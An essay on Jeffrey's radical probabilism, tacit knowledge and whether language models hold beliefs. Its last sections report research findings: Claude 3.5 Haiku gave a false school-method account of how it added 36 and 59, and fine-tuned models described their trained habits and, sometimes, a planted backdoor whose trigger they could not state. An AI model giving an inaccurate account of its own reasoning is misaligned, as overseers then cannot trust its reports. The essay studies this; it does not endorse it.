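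Jeffrey called his outlook radical probabilism. Bradley (2005), in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, explains that it rejects the ideas that learning must begin from some ideal, unbiased state and that only learning something for certain can justify changing a belief. On this view, a probability judgement need not rest on anything more basic than itself. Bradley adds that experience can also directly change how likely someone thinks it is that a cloth is linen *given* that it is green, which Jeffrey's rule doesn't allow. He concludes that such rules for changing beliefs are tools in the "art of judgment", not valid rules of inference.

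### What fixes the 0.6?

The person can use Jeffrey's rule to work out what to think about linen once her credence in green has reached 0.6, but the rule doesn't explain why a glimpse like hers should change it to 0.6. Carnap raised this difficulty, now known as the input problem, in letters to Jeffrey in 1957. According to Schwarz, Carnap had himself considered a rule like Jeffrey's and given it up because he couldn't solve the problem.

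How confident someone should be after an experience depends partly on how confident they were before it, so a type of experience should not have a fixed result, such as always taking the credence in green to 0.6. Someone who had just bought a cloth labelled blue, and gave green a credence of only 0.01, should not jump to 0.6 because of one look in bad light.

In 1978 Hartry Field proposed that experience fixes the size of the change instead. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning*, a post on Schwarz's blog, describes this as fixing the Bayes factors, the numbers by which evidence multiplies the odds. The odds on green were 0.3 to 0.7, or 3/7, and became 0.6 to 0.4, or 3/2, so the glimpse multiplied them by 3.5. The same glimpse would raise the confident buyer's probability for green only from 0.01 to about 0.034. This is much more plausible, because her earlier belief still affects the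 result.

Another advantage of multipliers is that they give the same result in either order. *Radical Probabilism* (Demski, 2020), an essay on theories of rational agents and AI, shows that the order of two Jeffrey updates can matter. Suppose *A* and *B* each have probability 0.5 and tend to be true together: both are true with probability 0.3, both are false with probability 0.3, and each is true without the other with probability 0.2. Setting *B* to 0.6 and then *A* to 0.6 leaves *B* at about 0.615, because raising *A* also raises *B*. In the other order, *A* ends at about 0.615 and *B* at 0.6. If each experience instead multiplies the odds on its own proposition by 1.5, both end at about 0.62 in either order.

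The computer scientist Judea Pearl recommended such multipliers, under the name "virtual evidence", for combining reports whose grounds are unknown. In Demski's example, friends examine an artefact to learn whether humans or ancient aliens made it. A metallurgist says the test results are four times as likely if humans made it, while an anthropologist thinks its style is twice as likely if aliens did. If we start with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of humans, we multiply by 4 and divide by 2 to get 6 to 1. We don't need to understand metallurgy or know what the anthropologist noticed, but we do have to assume that the two judgements are independent.

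In 1980, Daniel Garber objected that Field's rule treats repeated glimpses of the same tablecloth as independent evidence. If the person looks again from the same chair in the same light, and the cloth looks exactly as before, the rule multiplies the odds by 3.5 again, raising them from 1.5 to 5.25 and her credence in green to 0.84. After nine looks in all, the odds would be over 33,000 to 1. But each repeated look adds almost no evidence, because anything misleading about the first is probably still there. A look from another angle might add a good deal.

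Schwarz argues that this is a problem for any rule that uses only the new experience and the person's existing beliefs about ordinary things like tablecloths. Suppose someone else has reached the same credence of 0.6 in green by asking a friend. The glimpse should change this person's credence, but it should barely change that of the person who has just had one like it. The person who has already looked may remember looking, but she need not have any belief that says exactly how the cloth looked, since Jeffrey's approach was designed to avoid requiring such beliefs. In James Hawthorne's model, the effect of an experience also depends on earlier experiences. Schwarz finds this unattractive because past experiences then affect what someone should believe in a way that their present credences don't capture.

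### The tingling arm

David Christensen objected in 1992 that background beliefs affect what we should learn from almost any experience. How much a glimpse of a tablecloth should raise someone's confidence that it is green depends on what she believes about the lighting, her eyesight and the other tablecloths in the house. Jeffrey's rule can't explain this because it starts from the new credences in the colours. Konek reports in *The Art of Learning* that Jeffrey was content to treat this part of learning as a skill. A pathologist, for example, learns through training to tell from stained cells which tumour a patient probably has, often without knowing which features indicate it. Christensen replied that this leaves an important part of justification out of the theory.

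Jonathan Weisberg argued that Jeffrey's rule also gives wrong answers, even when its inputs are reasonable. In Konek's version of the problem, your left arm tingles and you start to think that you are having a heart attack. Then somebody tells you that you have been leaning on your elbow for an hour, which should reassure you, because leaning on a nerve can make an arm tingle. But before the tingling, you thought that leaning on your elbow had nothing to do with heart attacks, so your credence that you were leaning was, say, 0.5 whether or not you were about to have one. If you apply Jeffrey's rule to "heart attack" and "no heart attack", rigidity keeps your credence that you were leaning at 0.5 in both cases. Leaning is therefore still irrelevant to whether you are having a heart attack, and learning that you were leaning can't reassure you.

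The same thing can happen whenever someone might later discover that an experience was misleading, so Konek concludes that rigidity almost never holds. The objection is strong if Jeffrey's rule is meant to apply to every proposition the person might consider. But if she has no serious doubts about the lamp, applying the rule to the colours will still give roughly the right credence in linen. It will mainly be wrong about what she should think if the lamp turns out to be odd.

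Konek proposes instead that, after having an experience, you estimate how likely that very experience was in each possible situation, and then use Bayes's theorem as if you had held those opinions all along. In the example, your initial credence in a heart attack is 0.001. You estimate the chance of the tingling, and of the panic it causes, at 0.99 if you are having a heart attack, 0.1 if you are only leaning on your elbow, and 0.01 if you are doing neither. Your credence in a heart attack should then be only about 0.018, and your credence that you have been leaning should be about 0.90. Learning for certain that you were leaning would lower your credence in a heart attack to about 0.010, so leaning is now relevant to whether you are having one, as it should be.

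This also answers Garber's objection. Once the cloth has looked a certain way from your chair, you should be almost certain it will look that way again, whatever its colour, so a second look hardly changes the odds.

Konek doesn't think people literally make these estimates, any more than someone catching a ball calculates its path. They only have to change their credences as if they had made them. He proves that people who update in any other way can expect less accurate credences over their lives, according to every possible assignment of chances. However, he still relies on skill to produce good estimates. He has replaced the question of why green should go to 0.6 with the question of how likely such a glimpse was for each colour. This is some progress, since we at least know what makes an estimate of a chance accurate.

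### A robot with bare tags

Schwarz approaches the input problem by asking how to design a robot that hunts for objects such as mushrooms. Light strikes the robot's sensors, which send an electrical signal to a database of probabilities. The robot can't work out exactly what is out there from the signal alone, because a red cube in white light can produce the same signal as a white cube in red light, and a small cube nearby can produce the same signal as a larger one further away. If each signal set the probabilities of these possibilities to fixed values, the robot would lose whatever it had already learned. A better design stores how likely each signal is in each situation and has the robot conditionalize on the signal it receives.

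Schwarz argues that a mushroom-hunting robot needs only an extra item in its database for each signal, not beliefs about electrochemistry. The items could be bare tags, "A", "B" and "C", as long as the robot becomes certain of the right one when a signal arrives. He calls these items imaginary propositions and claims about the environment real ones, by analogy with imaginary and real numbers.

Suppose the robot looks at the tablecloth and receives a signal tagged *K*. It had given *K* a probability of 0.35 if the cloth was green and 0.1 if it was blue. Given its credences of 0.3 in green and 0.7 in blue, the total probability of *K* was 0.105 + 0.07 = 0.175, so its new credence in green is 0.105/0.175 = 0.6. Its credences about the cloth's colour and material change as Jeffrey's rule requires, provided that *K* bears on the material only through the colour, but the 0.6 is now derived from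 the robot's earlier probabilities. If the robot then considers *K* very likely to recur from the same position, and equally likely for either colour, receiving *K* again leaves its credence in green at 0.6.

The tags can also account for background beliefs. Suppose the robot thinks there is an even chance that the lamp has a green bulb, which can make blue cloths look green. If the cloth is blue, the robot gives *K* a probability of 0.18 with a green bulb and 0.02 with an ordinary one. These average to 0.1, so the glimpse still brings its credence in a green cloth to 0.6. The bulb was irrelevant to the cloth's colour before the glimpse, but the tag makes it relevant: the robot's credence in a green cloth now falls to about 0.45 if it learns that the bulb is green, and rises to about 0.88 if it learns that the bulb is ordinary.

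The model includes no reason why *K* should be more likely for a green cloth. The mathematics allows a robot to start with probabilities that make *K* strong evidence that Johannes Kepler poisoned Tycho Brahe. Schwarz accepts that there must be further constraints on reasonable starting points. He mentions the suggestion that the starting probabilities should match how often signals and situations actually occur together, but he doesn't commit to any explanation. Carnap could therefore ask the same question about the 0.35 and the 0.1 that he asked about the 0.6. The robot can at least improve these numbers if it learns from experience that its lamps or sensors are unreliable.

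Real brains could only approximate this model, because exact conditionalization over so many possibilities would take far too much computing. Schwarz speculates that the senses might first produce a single best guess about the environment and then pass it on as a signal. This would help explain the Müller-Lyer illusion, since the senses would produce the guess that the lines are unequal without using the viewer's knowledge that they are equal. On this view, the viewer doesn't conditionalize on the proposition that one line is longer, even though the lines look that way, because she doesn't become certain of it.

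### Adding finer possibilities

In 1982 Diaconis and Zabell asked more generally when we can represent a change in credences as conditionalization, if we are free to add new possibilities. Jeffrey called this superconditioning, and they proved that it is nearly always possible. It requires only that there be some number *B* such that no possibility's new probability is more than *B* times its old one. With finitely many possibilities, this means only that no possibility's probability rises from zero.

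The tablecloth example passes easily. We can add an event that is certain if the cloth is green and has a probability of 2/7 if it is blue. Its total probability is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and conditionalizing on it raises the probability of green to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The event is 3.5 times as likely if the cloth is green, which is the same multiplier as in Field's account. But a blow on the head that raised someone's credence in green from 0.3 to 0.6 would pass just as easily.

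Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, gets a stricter test by considering every way a person's credences might change, not just the way they did. He proves that conditionalization can represent all these possible changes together exactly when the old credences are a weighted average of the possible new ones. Suppose a glimpse will leave a person's credence that the cloth is green at either 0.6 or 0.2. A starting credence of 0.3 passes, because 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.3. If the glimpse will instead leave it at either 0.6 or 0.4, a starting credence of 0.3 fails, because every weighted average of those numbers is at least 0.4. The person would become more confident in green whatever happened, which is a sign that they are not learning about the cloth.

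David Lewis regarded conditionalization as advice for an idealized thinker who never mistakes the evidence, and Jeffrey's rule as advice for the rest of us. Huttegger thinks his result makes this contrast less sharp, because anyone whose Jeffrey updates pass the test has an ideal counterpart who makes the same changes in credence by conditionalizing. Brian Skyrms had earlier suggested that an engineer might be unable to describe a machine's updates as conditionalization even though its low-level code was conditionalizing. Human brains might unconsciously do something similar. The theorem gives the conditions under which such an account is possible, but doesn't establish whether it is true of any actual brain.

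Passing the test doesn't guarantee that someone has learned anything. Huttegger says that the added propositions might be "mere mathematical artifacts". In his example, a person could end up in either of two states of opinion, and in each they would give a probability of 0.9 to being in the other. They would be badly wrong about their own state either way, but with a suitable starting point the change still passes. He therefore treats the test as necessary but not sufficient for rational learning.

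### Is there a proposition after all?

If we call every event in a probability model a proposition, then the tags and the events that superconditioning adds are all propositions. This preserves the claim that only propositions can support one another, but makes it nearly trivial, because "proposition" now applies to anything in the model that has a probability.

The claim is more interesting if propositions have to be true or false. Schwarz sees no need to give tags truth values. The robot's probabilities for them encode how it is disposed to change its beliefs when signals arrive, rather than describing the world. If he is right, *K* is neither true nor false but still doubles the probability of green. The formula for support then holds even though *K* has no accuracy conditions.

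The same isn't true of contradiction. *K* doesn't represent the cloth as green, so "The cloth is blue" doesn't contradict it. The robot can be certain of *K* and still believe that the cloth is blue, because a tag is compatible with many claims about the world, and perhaps with all of them. Tags do exclude one another, but that is because the robot can't receive two different signals at once.

One could still read *K* as true whenever the corresponding signal arrives. The robot would then have a true belief about its own sensors, under a label it can't translate into electrochemistry. Schwarz considers this reading but prefers to reserve "belief" for attitudes that are directly about ways the world might be. His preference is reasonable, but the robot would behave the same way on either reading, so the mathematics doesn't settle whether the model restores propositional evidence or shows how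 a system can do without it.

On either reading, the tags differ from the sense data that Sellars attacked. The robot doesn't have to introspect its tags, describe them, or use them as premises for conclusions about the cloth, and no tag logically implies a claim about the world. Schwarz suggests that a robot like this might be tempted to believe in non-physical facts about experience, even if it and its world were entirely physical, because it would always be certain of something that no amount of physics seemed to settle.

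Superconditioning gives less reason to think that there really is an evidential proposition. We learn nothing about what the person saw from the fact that we could add a suitable event to the tablecloth example. Konek comes closer to identifying an evidential proposition, because "I had that experience" can be true or false. But a person can think it only after having the experience, so she has no earlier credences involving it. Ordinary conditionalization needs those credences, so Konek has to say that people update *as if* they had them.

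### Was the voice a reason or a cause?

Davidson held that sensations cause beliefs but are not reasons for them. Jeffrey's formula is compatible with this, because the experience doesn't appear in it. If hearing Gielgud's voice brings your credence that the voice is his to 0.9, the formula determines how your other credences change. They would change in the same way if a drug had brought that credence to 0.9.

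Jeffrey clearly thought that the voice was more than a cause of the belief. He writes that you can have good reason to be pretty sure it was Gielgud without being able to say what about the voice convinced you, which fits the earlier distinction between having a reason and being able to state it. You could still say that the reader sounded like Gielgud, and that may be a perfectly good answer to the question of why you believe it was him. But it doesn't explain why your confidence should be 0.9, because a poor imitation and an unmistakable performance might both sound like Gielgud, and they should not both make you that confident.

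Schwarz also denies that the link between perception and belief is merely causal. A chemist who sees a litmus strip turn red isn't free to believe whatever she likes about the solution. This shows that some responses to an experience are better than others, but not that the experience is a reason for belief. Lyons could agree about the chemist and explain her justification by the reliability of her eyes and her training. Jeffrey's critics similarly question whether he can treat probabilities as subjective and still regard some judgements as better than others. *Radical Probabilism Revisited* argues that he can.

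The voice does differ from the drug in ways that seem to matter. Your credence depends on features of the sound that distinguish Gielgud from Olivier, and you consciously hear those features even if you can't name them. Raleigh and Hopp could count that awareness as your reason. Davidson would presumably answer that your reason is some belief about the voice. Jeffrey's rule gives the same result for the voice and the drug, so someone can accept it without taking either side.

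### Uncertain observations in AI theory

Demski wrote *Radical Probabilism* for readers used to thinking of an ideal AI as a Bayesian that conditionalizes on its observations. In an imaginary dialogue, a "Dogmatic Probabilist" tells Jeffrey that even in dim light the observer must be certain of *something*. He first suggests the experience of looking at a cloth, but Jeffrey replies that it might not have been a cloth. He then suggests the light striking the retina and the activity of its cells. Jeffrey answers that the retina processes these signals before sending them on, that the optic nerve is noisy, and that any certainty in one part of the brain would become only a probability on its way to the next. The Dogmatic Probabilist partly concedes the point about humans but says he would never deliberately design an AI with uncertain observations.

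He has a point, because Schwarz's robot shows how to avoid them. Even if its sensors are noisy and its wiring is poor, the robot can be certain of the tag for whatever signal reaches the database. It accounts for the noise when it estimates how likely each tag is in each situation. A system can therefore treat a signal as given even when noise limits what the signal can reveal about the cloth.

Demski largely agrees that the view would seem uninteresting to most Bayesians who design agents, but values it because it lets a reasoner change its mind by thinking for longer, without observing anything new. For example, a reasoner might apply a rule of thumb to a large number and become almost sure that the number is prime. Ordinary conditionalization cannot represent this discovery, because a prime number is prime in every possible world, so an ideal Bayesian is already certain of it. Scott Garrabrant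 and colleagues developed a method called logical induction for giving probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them, and Demski treats it as a detailed version of Jeffrey's approach.

Such a reasoner often can't predict what it will conclude, so it has no fixed rule for updating. In the usual argument for conditionalization, anyone who updates differently will accept a series of bets that is sure to lose money. According to Demski, this argument works only if the bookmaker knows in advance how the person will update. Without that knowledge, almost any single change is allowed, except raising a probability from zero.

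A reasoner's present credence should still equal the average of the credences it expects to have later. If it will sell a bet on green for 30 pence today and expects to value the same bet at 40 pence tomorrow, a bookmaker can profit from the difference. This constraint closely resembles Huttegger's requirement that old credences be an average of the possible new ones. Demski adds that credences should eventually settle down instead of swinging back and forth forever. Relatedly, Vovk (2023) proves in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* that if two forecasters keep issuing probabilities for the whole future, either events discredit at least one of them or their forecasts converge. Vovk also extends this result in the spirit of Jeffrey's radical probabilism.

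These constraints don't determine which changes a reasoner should trust. Demski imagines a reasoner that could either think hard about a question or take a psychedelic pill that rearranges its beliefs. It should trust what it would conclude by thinking but not what it would believe after the pill, even though both could produce credences that fit the laws of probability equally well. To tell the two cases apart, it needs some idea of what counts as continuing to reason and what counts as an interruption. Demski admits that people have no precise account of this even for their own thinking.

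## Can tacit knowledge conflict with what someone says they believe?

A pathologist who recognizes tumours without knowing which features she relies on may have a false theory about how she does it. Similarly, to turn left at speed, a cyclist first turns the handlebars slightly to the right, which tips the bicycle to the left, but many experienced riders would deny that they do this. Their tacit knowledge may not contradict their stated belief, because riding is a skill, and it isn't obvious that a skill has any content that could contradict a belief. Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky think speakers also have tacit knowledge of the rules of their grammar, and a rule looks more like something a person could contradict.

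### Maxims for a bad chess player

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who popularized the phrase "tacit knowledge", also wrote about cyclists. A rider who starts to fall steers into the fall, and for a given tilt, the curve needed to regain balance has four times the radius at twice the speed. Riders follow this rule without having heard of it, and learning it would not help a beginner stay upright.

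Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, had already argued that knowing how to do something is not a matter of knowing truths. He gave the example of a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and maxim he can think of. The opponent could memorize them all and still play badly, because he might not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it.

Ryle's main argument is that acting intelligently cannot always require first considering a proposition about how to act, because this would lead to a regress. People can also consider propositions intelligently or stupidly. A player might, for example, think of the wrong maxim at the wrong moment. If considering a proposition intelligently required first considering another one, and so on, no intelligent act could ever begin.

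He adapts a second regress from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands the premises of an argument and its conclusion but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds another proposition, that if the premises are true then so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts this too but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. More propositions of the same kind won't help, because the pupil lacks the ability to move from premises to conclusion. So even when one proposition supports another, a thinker needs a skill to use that support.

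The first regress has a well-known weakness. It assumes that people have to contemplate a proposition to use their knowledge of it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* shows by listing the premises. Carl Ginet pointed out that someone leaving a room uses the knowledge that turning the knob will open the door, usually without formulating that thought. One can repair the argument by assuming instead that using knowledge requires knowing *how* to use it. But Jason Stanley replies that using know-how would then require further know-how, so Ryle would face the same regress as his opponents. The argument therefore seems to refute the idea that people consult maxims before they act, but not the idea that know-how is knowledge of a proposition.

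### Knowing a proposition in a practical way

Stanley and Timothy Williamson defend that idea. In a passage that *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* quotes, they say that Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride, and she entertains this proposition "under a practical mode of presentation".

Stanley and Williamson need this last condition to handle cases like this one. A swimming instructor points to a swimmer and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes the instructor, and the instructor is right, but the beginner would still drown in deep water. On their account, the beginner knows the proposition only by watching, while the swimmer knows it practically.

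Critics find practical modes of presentation obscure, or suspect that they are know-how under another name. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that they don't solve the problem. Stanley later suggested doing without them. He proposed that the beginner instead needs to know that this is a way to swim *given her present physical state*. Glick has a counterexample to this too. Mary, a skilled swimmer, forgets how she swims. She watches a recording of herself from the day before and learns that this is how she can swim in her present state, but she would still drown. Carlotta Pavese has tried to make practical modes less mysterious by comparing them to computer programs, which break a task into operations the system can already perform. Anyone who represents swimming in this way can swim. This makes the notion clearer, though a follower of Ryle could say that the ability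 now explains most of the know-how.

On Stanley and Williamson's view, the mistaken cyclist's know-how contradicts what she says. She knows that a certain way of moving, which includes steering right, is a way to turn left, but she also believes that turning left never involves steering right. These propositions can't both be true. She doesn't notice the conflict because she knows the first one only practically and doesn't recognize her own way of moving in the description she rejects. On Ryle's view, her skill doesn't contradict anything. Her claim is false because she does steer right when she turns left, and a slow-motion film would be enough to correct her.

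### The linguist and the stored rule

Ryle also dismissed as a "shuffle" the claim that a good reasoner knows the formulas of logic "implicitly". Chomsky's claim about grammar is different, despite the apparent similarity, because it is a hypothesis about stored information that helps to cause a speaker's judgements. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, called such states "subdoxastic", meaning that they help to produce beliefs but are not themselves beliefs.

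Stich gives two further examples. Bela Julesz showed each eye a copy of the same random 100-by-100 pattern of black and white dots, but in one copy he had shifted a section sideways. Viewers saw that section in front of the rest or behind it. Something in them had measured the difference between the two images, but they couldn't say why the section looked nearer or farther away. E. H. Hess showed men two photographs of a girl that were identical except that he had retouched one to enlarge her pupils. The men regularly found her more attractive in the retouched photograph, but most of them couldn't point to any difference.

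According to Stich, these states differ from beliefs in two ways. People normally can't report them or become conscious of them, and they are largely cut off from inference. A belief can combine with almost any other belief to produce a new one. Suppose a linguist believes that if a certain rule *r* is part of English grammar, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken, and that *r* is in fact among the rules stored in her head. She will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, although she would if she believed that *r* was part of the grammar.

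Such a linguist could publish a theory that denies *r* while using *r* to understand what she reads. Declan Smithies (2019), in a blog post with the same title as Stich's paper, says that this would not be irrational, because rationality requires people's beliefs to cohere with one another but not with their subdoxastic states. If she *believed* both *r* and its negation, she would have to give one up.

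Smithies disagrees with Stich about why a stored rule isn't a belief. He imagines someone whose stored rule does combine with her beliefs, so that she concludes that Chomsky is mistaken, although she isn't disposed to judge that the rule holds. Smithies thinks she would be irrational to draw this conclusion, so the rule can't be a belief, and he thinks this is because it isn't accessible to consciousness. But one could equally say that she believes the rule without realizing it, since she reasons from it. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues more generally that non-verbal states seem to be about as good candidates for belief as verbal ones, since both meet the usual standards imperfectly.

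Gilbert Harman thought that perception involves inference starting from the stimulation of the retina. Because he also thought that only beliefs take part in inference, he counted retinal stimulations as beliefs. Stich accepts that inference may well start at the retina, but concludes that states other than beliefs can take part in it. If Stich is right, Davidson's claim that only a belief can be a reason for a belief needs more support than the observation that people infer beliefs from other beliefs.

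The linguist isn't irrational, but the contents of her two states might still contradict each other, as an out-of-date map in a drawer contradicts what its owner believes. This is harder to show for a stored rule than for a map. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that linguists state such rules using concepts most speakers don't have, so if propositions are structures of concepts, it is unclear which proposition an ordinary speaker's state could have as its content. The stored rule might also be more like an instruction than a description. An instruction such as "Put the verb second" can't be true or false, so it can't contradict anything. On Stich's account, a state represents that *r* if it resembles the belief that *r* in its causes or effects. This resemblance is a matter of degree, so there may be no definite answer as to whether the linguist's grammar contradicts her theory.

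### How a verdict refutes a theory

A speaker can discover that her theory is wrong without settling any of this. Suppose she says that English speakers can always leave out the word "that" when it introduces a description of a noun. "The dog that I fed ran away" supports her, because "The dog I fed ran away" is fine. But when she leaves "that" out of "The dog that bit me ran away", she gets "The dog bit me ran away", which sounds wrong to her.

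1. She hears "The dog bit me ran away", and her stored grammar processes it in some way she knows nothing about.
2. She comes to believe that it is not a grammatical sentence.
3. Her stated rule entails that it is.
4. So her rule and her verdict can't both be true.

The second step introduces a proposition. Stich treats the speaker's verdict as a belief, even though she doesn't infer it from other beliefs and can't say how she reached it, so the contradiction is between two ordinary beliefs. Her stored grammar can take any form that produces the verdict, much as a glimpse of a tablecloth can change someone's credences without giving them a sentence about what they saw.

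A speaker's judgments about sentences are evidence about her grammar, but they can mislead, so she can sometimes keep a rule she believes even when a judgment conflicts with it. Most people who hear "The horse raced past the barn fell" think it is ungrammatical, but it has the same structure as "The horse ridden past the barn fell", which is grammatical. Someone who sees this should reject her first judgment and keep the rule it conflicted with.

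Some philosophers would say the conflict starts earlier, at least for knowledge of meaning. Waights Hickman, in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, defends the view that speakers know the semantic principles of their language and that this knowledge is implicit rather than tacit, because it is rationally accessible. If so, a speaker with a false theory of what her words mean already knows something that contradicts it before she considers any example. This is fairly plausible for the meaning of "bachelor" but less so for when "that" is optional, since most speakers have to try out sentences to find the answer.

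### A hundred sentences

A speaker's judgements can show that a rule she states is false, but not which rule she follows instead. W. V. Quine objected to Chomsky that many different sets of rules fit the same judgements. If the speaker can't state any of them, it is unclear what makes one set the one she follows.

Gareth Evans answered with a tiny language of ten names and ten predicates, which combine to make 100 sentences with meanings such as "John is bald" and "Harry is happy". The blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) compares three theories of this language. The first has 100 axioms, one for the meaning of each sentence. The second has 21 axioms, one for each name, one for each predicate and one for combining them. The third has only 20, because it builds the rule for combining names and predicates into the predicate axioms. Each sentence has the same meaning in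 all three theories.

Evans proposed that tacitly knowing a theory means having a separate disposition for each expression that has its own axiom. Wright (1986) explains that, on this view, the right theory depends on the causal structure of the physical states behind the dispositions. How a speaker gains or loses words is evidence about that structure. If a speaker who forgets what "John is bald" means also loses the other nine sentences about John, that is evidence against the list. Martin Davies turned this into a test, on which a speaker tacitly knows a rule if some component in the speaker acts as a "causal common factor" behind all the judgements that share the corresponding pattern.

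Davies saw that patterns of loss could be misleading. Suppose someone memorizes the whole list and stores it in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells, where each cell needs two nutrients, one shared by its row and one by its column. If one nutrient runs out, the person might lose every sentence about John at once, as if they had forgotten an axiom. But the nutrients have nothing to do with the information in the cells. Davies therefore also considers how speakers revise what they know. If someone learns that a predicate means "is hairy" and not "is bald", and immediately understands all ten of its sentences differently, their understanding of those sentences probably depends on a single piece of information. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* raises doubts about this solution, because someone might invent a story like the nutrient one for revision as well.

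The post also denies that what the test identifies is knowledge at all, since it isn't connected to the speaker's reasons or concepts. Evans had already conceded that it isn't belief. Someone who believes a substance is poisonous can avoid it, keep it from their family, give it to an enemy, or take small doses to build up resistance, but people use tacit knowledge of grammar only to speak and understand. Whatever we call it, the test lets us say that a speaker is wrong about herself. Someone who claimed to have learned the 100 sentences one by one might be right about what every sentence means but wrong about how she understands them. Her verdicts couldn't show this, because all three theories predict the same ones.

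### The Eiffel Tower in Rome

In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) applies Davies's test to language models. She begins with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions. It may have memorized each sentence separately, or it may have one component that completes every sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" and another that completes every sentence about the Brandenburg Gate with "Berlin". The network has tacit knowledge of where the attractions are only in the second case. A researcher can distinguish the cases by changing one component and checking whether the completions of all the sentences about the Eiffel Tower change together.

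Davies argued in 1990 that neural networks of the usual kind would fail his test for tacit knowledge, which requires inputs with the same meaning to share some property that sends them through the same process. In such a network, the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs slightly from the pattern for it in "a cup of coffee", so the two patterns may have no such property in common. Budding thinks this requirement is too strict. Language models give words with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, and she argues that this similarity is enough if it leads the network to process the words in the same way.

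Her evidence that it does is a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues of how GPT-J, an early language model, and a related model recall facts. They scrambled a model's activations until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored them a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. This pointed to certain modules in the middle layers. They then altered the weights of one module so that the model would say the Eiffel Tower was in Rome. The edited model usually gave the new answer for paraphrases of the original sentence too, and its answers about unrelated facts mostly stayed the same.

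Budding calls this evidence preliminary, and a later result weakens it. Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits at other locations worked about as well as edits at the ones Meng's method identified. An edit can therefore change an answer by overriding its original cause. If an edit changes all the answers uniformly, that shows the module can control them, but not that it did so before.

If the models do have this kind of tacit knowledge, it seems less isolated than a stored rule of grammar. In an example Budding describes, researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, and the model then generated text in which people walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. The edited information had combined with other information to produce a new conclusion, as Stich expects beliefs to do. It remains an open question whether this is enough to make it a belief.

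### Adding 36 and 59

Anthropic's researchers found that a model described its own reasoning incorrectly, as a person might. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. They broke its activations down into interpretable components, mapped which components influenced which, and checked the map by suppressing some of them. One pathway estimated that the sum was near 92, while a parallel pathway computed only the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer.

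When the researchers asked the model how it had got this answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the one, and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own method of doing it.

The route for the last digit does fairly well on Davies's test. The component for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in quite different texts, for example when the model had to work out the year of a journal volume from its number. So the route looks like a common cause of the model's answers to many sums, rather than a memory of this one.

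It is less clear that anything in the model *contradicted* its explanation. We might say that one route represents the sum as being near 92 and the other represents it as ending in 5. Both are true, and both are consistent with 6 and 9 making 15. Neither route represents how the model adds. The explanation is false because of what happened in the network, just as the cyclist's claim is false because of what she does with the handlebars. The claim that the model used two parallel routes and carried nothing does conflict with the explanation, but that claim comes from the researchers.

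This case also differs from the speaker's mistake about "that", where her verdict could refute her rule because the rule predicted a different one. Here, the school method and the parallel routes both give 95, so the right answer can't show which one the model used. Its mistakes might show this, if a bad estimate sometimes produced an answer with the right last digit but the wrong tens digit. Otherwise, someone has to examine the model's internal computation.

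### Models that describe their own habits

Jan Betley and colleagues reported a more successful kind of self-description in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on a narrow set of multiple-choice questions about economic decisions, such as whether to take a guaranteed sum or gamble on a larger one. One version learned always to choose the riskier option, and another the safer one, but none of the training examples described either choice as risky or cautious. The researchers then asked the models about themselves, without showing them any of the examples. The model trained on gambles tended to describe itself as bold, and it rated its appetite for risk higher on a scale from 0 to 100 than the model trained on safe choices did. Models trained to write insecure code similarly described their code as insecure.

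The researchers gave some models a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. These models could sometimes report that they had a backdoor, but by default they could not state the trigger.

Even if a habit of choosing gambles has no content, "I am bold" is true or false, and a record of the model's choices could support or contradict it. The model's description was largely accurate, but that doesn't show that the model based it on the habit. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a very small adjustment to a model's weights could produce this kind of self-description, and that adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations reproduced most of the effect. This suggests that training may shift a single factor that affects both what a model chooses and how it describes itself. Similarly, a good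 mood might lead someone to place a large bet and call himself adventurous, even if he never thought about the bet when describing himself.

An earlier experiment gives better evidence that models can draw on something internal. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical questions. These models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same records of it, and when the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions about itself changed too. Since the other models had the same outside evidence, the advantage presumably came from something internal. But the models predicted only what they would answer, not how they would reach it. Claude could pass a test like this by predicting that it would say 95, and still be wrong when it says it carried the one.

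## What would make an internal state of a neural network a belief?

Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 was wrong, so asking a model about itself is not a reliable way to learn what goes on inside it or, presumably, what it believes. The philosopher Donald Davidson worked on a version of this problem in 1973. He asked how anyone could work out what a stranger believes and means, starting with no knowledge of either, and called the task radical interpretation.

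### Solving for Karl

Davidson's interpreter has only the stranger's behaviour as evidence. A man who says "Es regnet" whenever it rains probably means that it is raining, but only if he believes at those times that it is raining, and the interpreter doesn't yet know what he believes. Davidson's solution was to assume that the man's beliefs are mostly true and consistent, which philosophers call the principle of charity.

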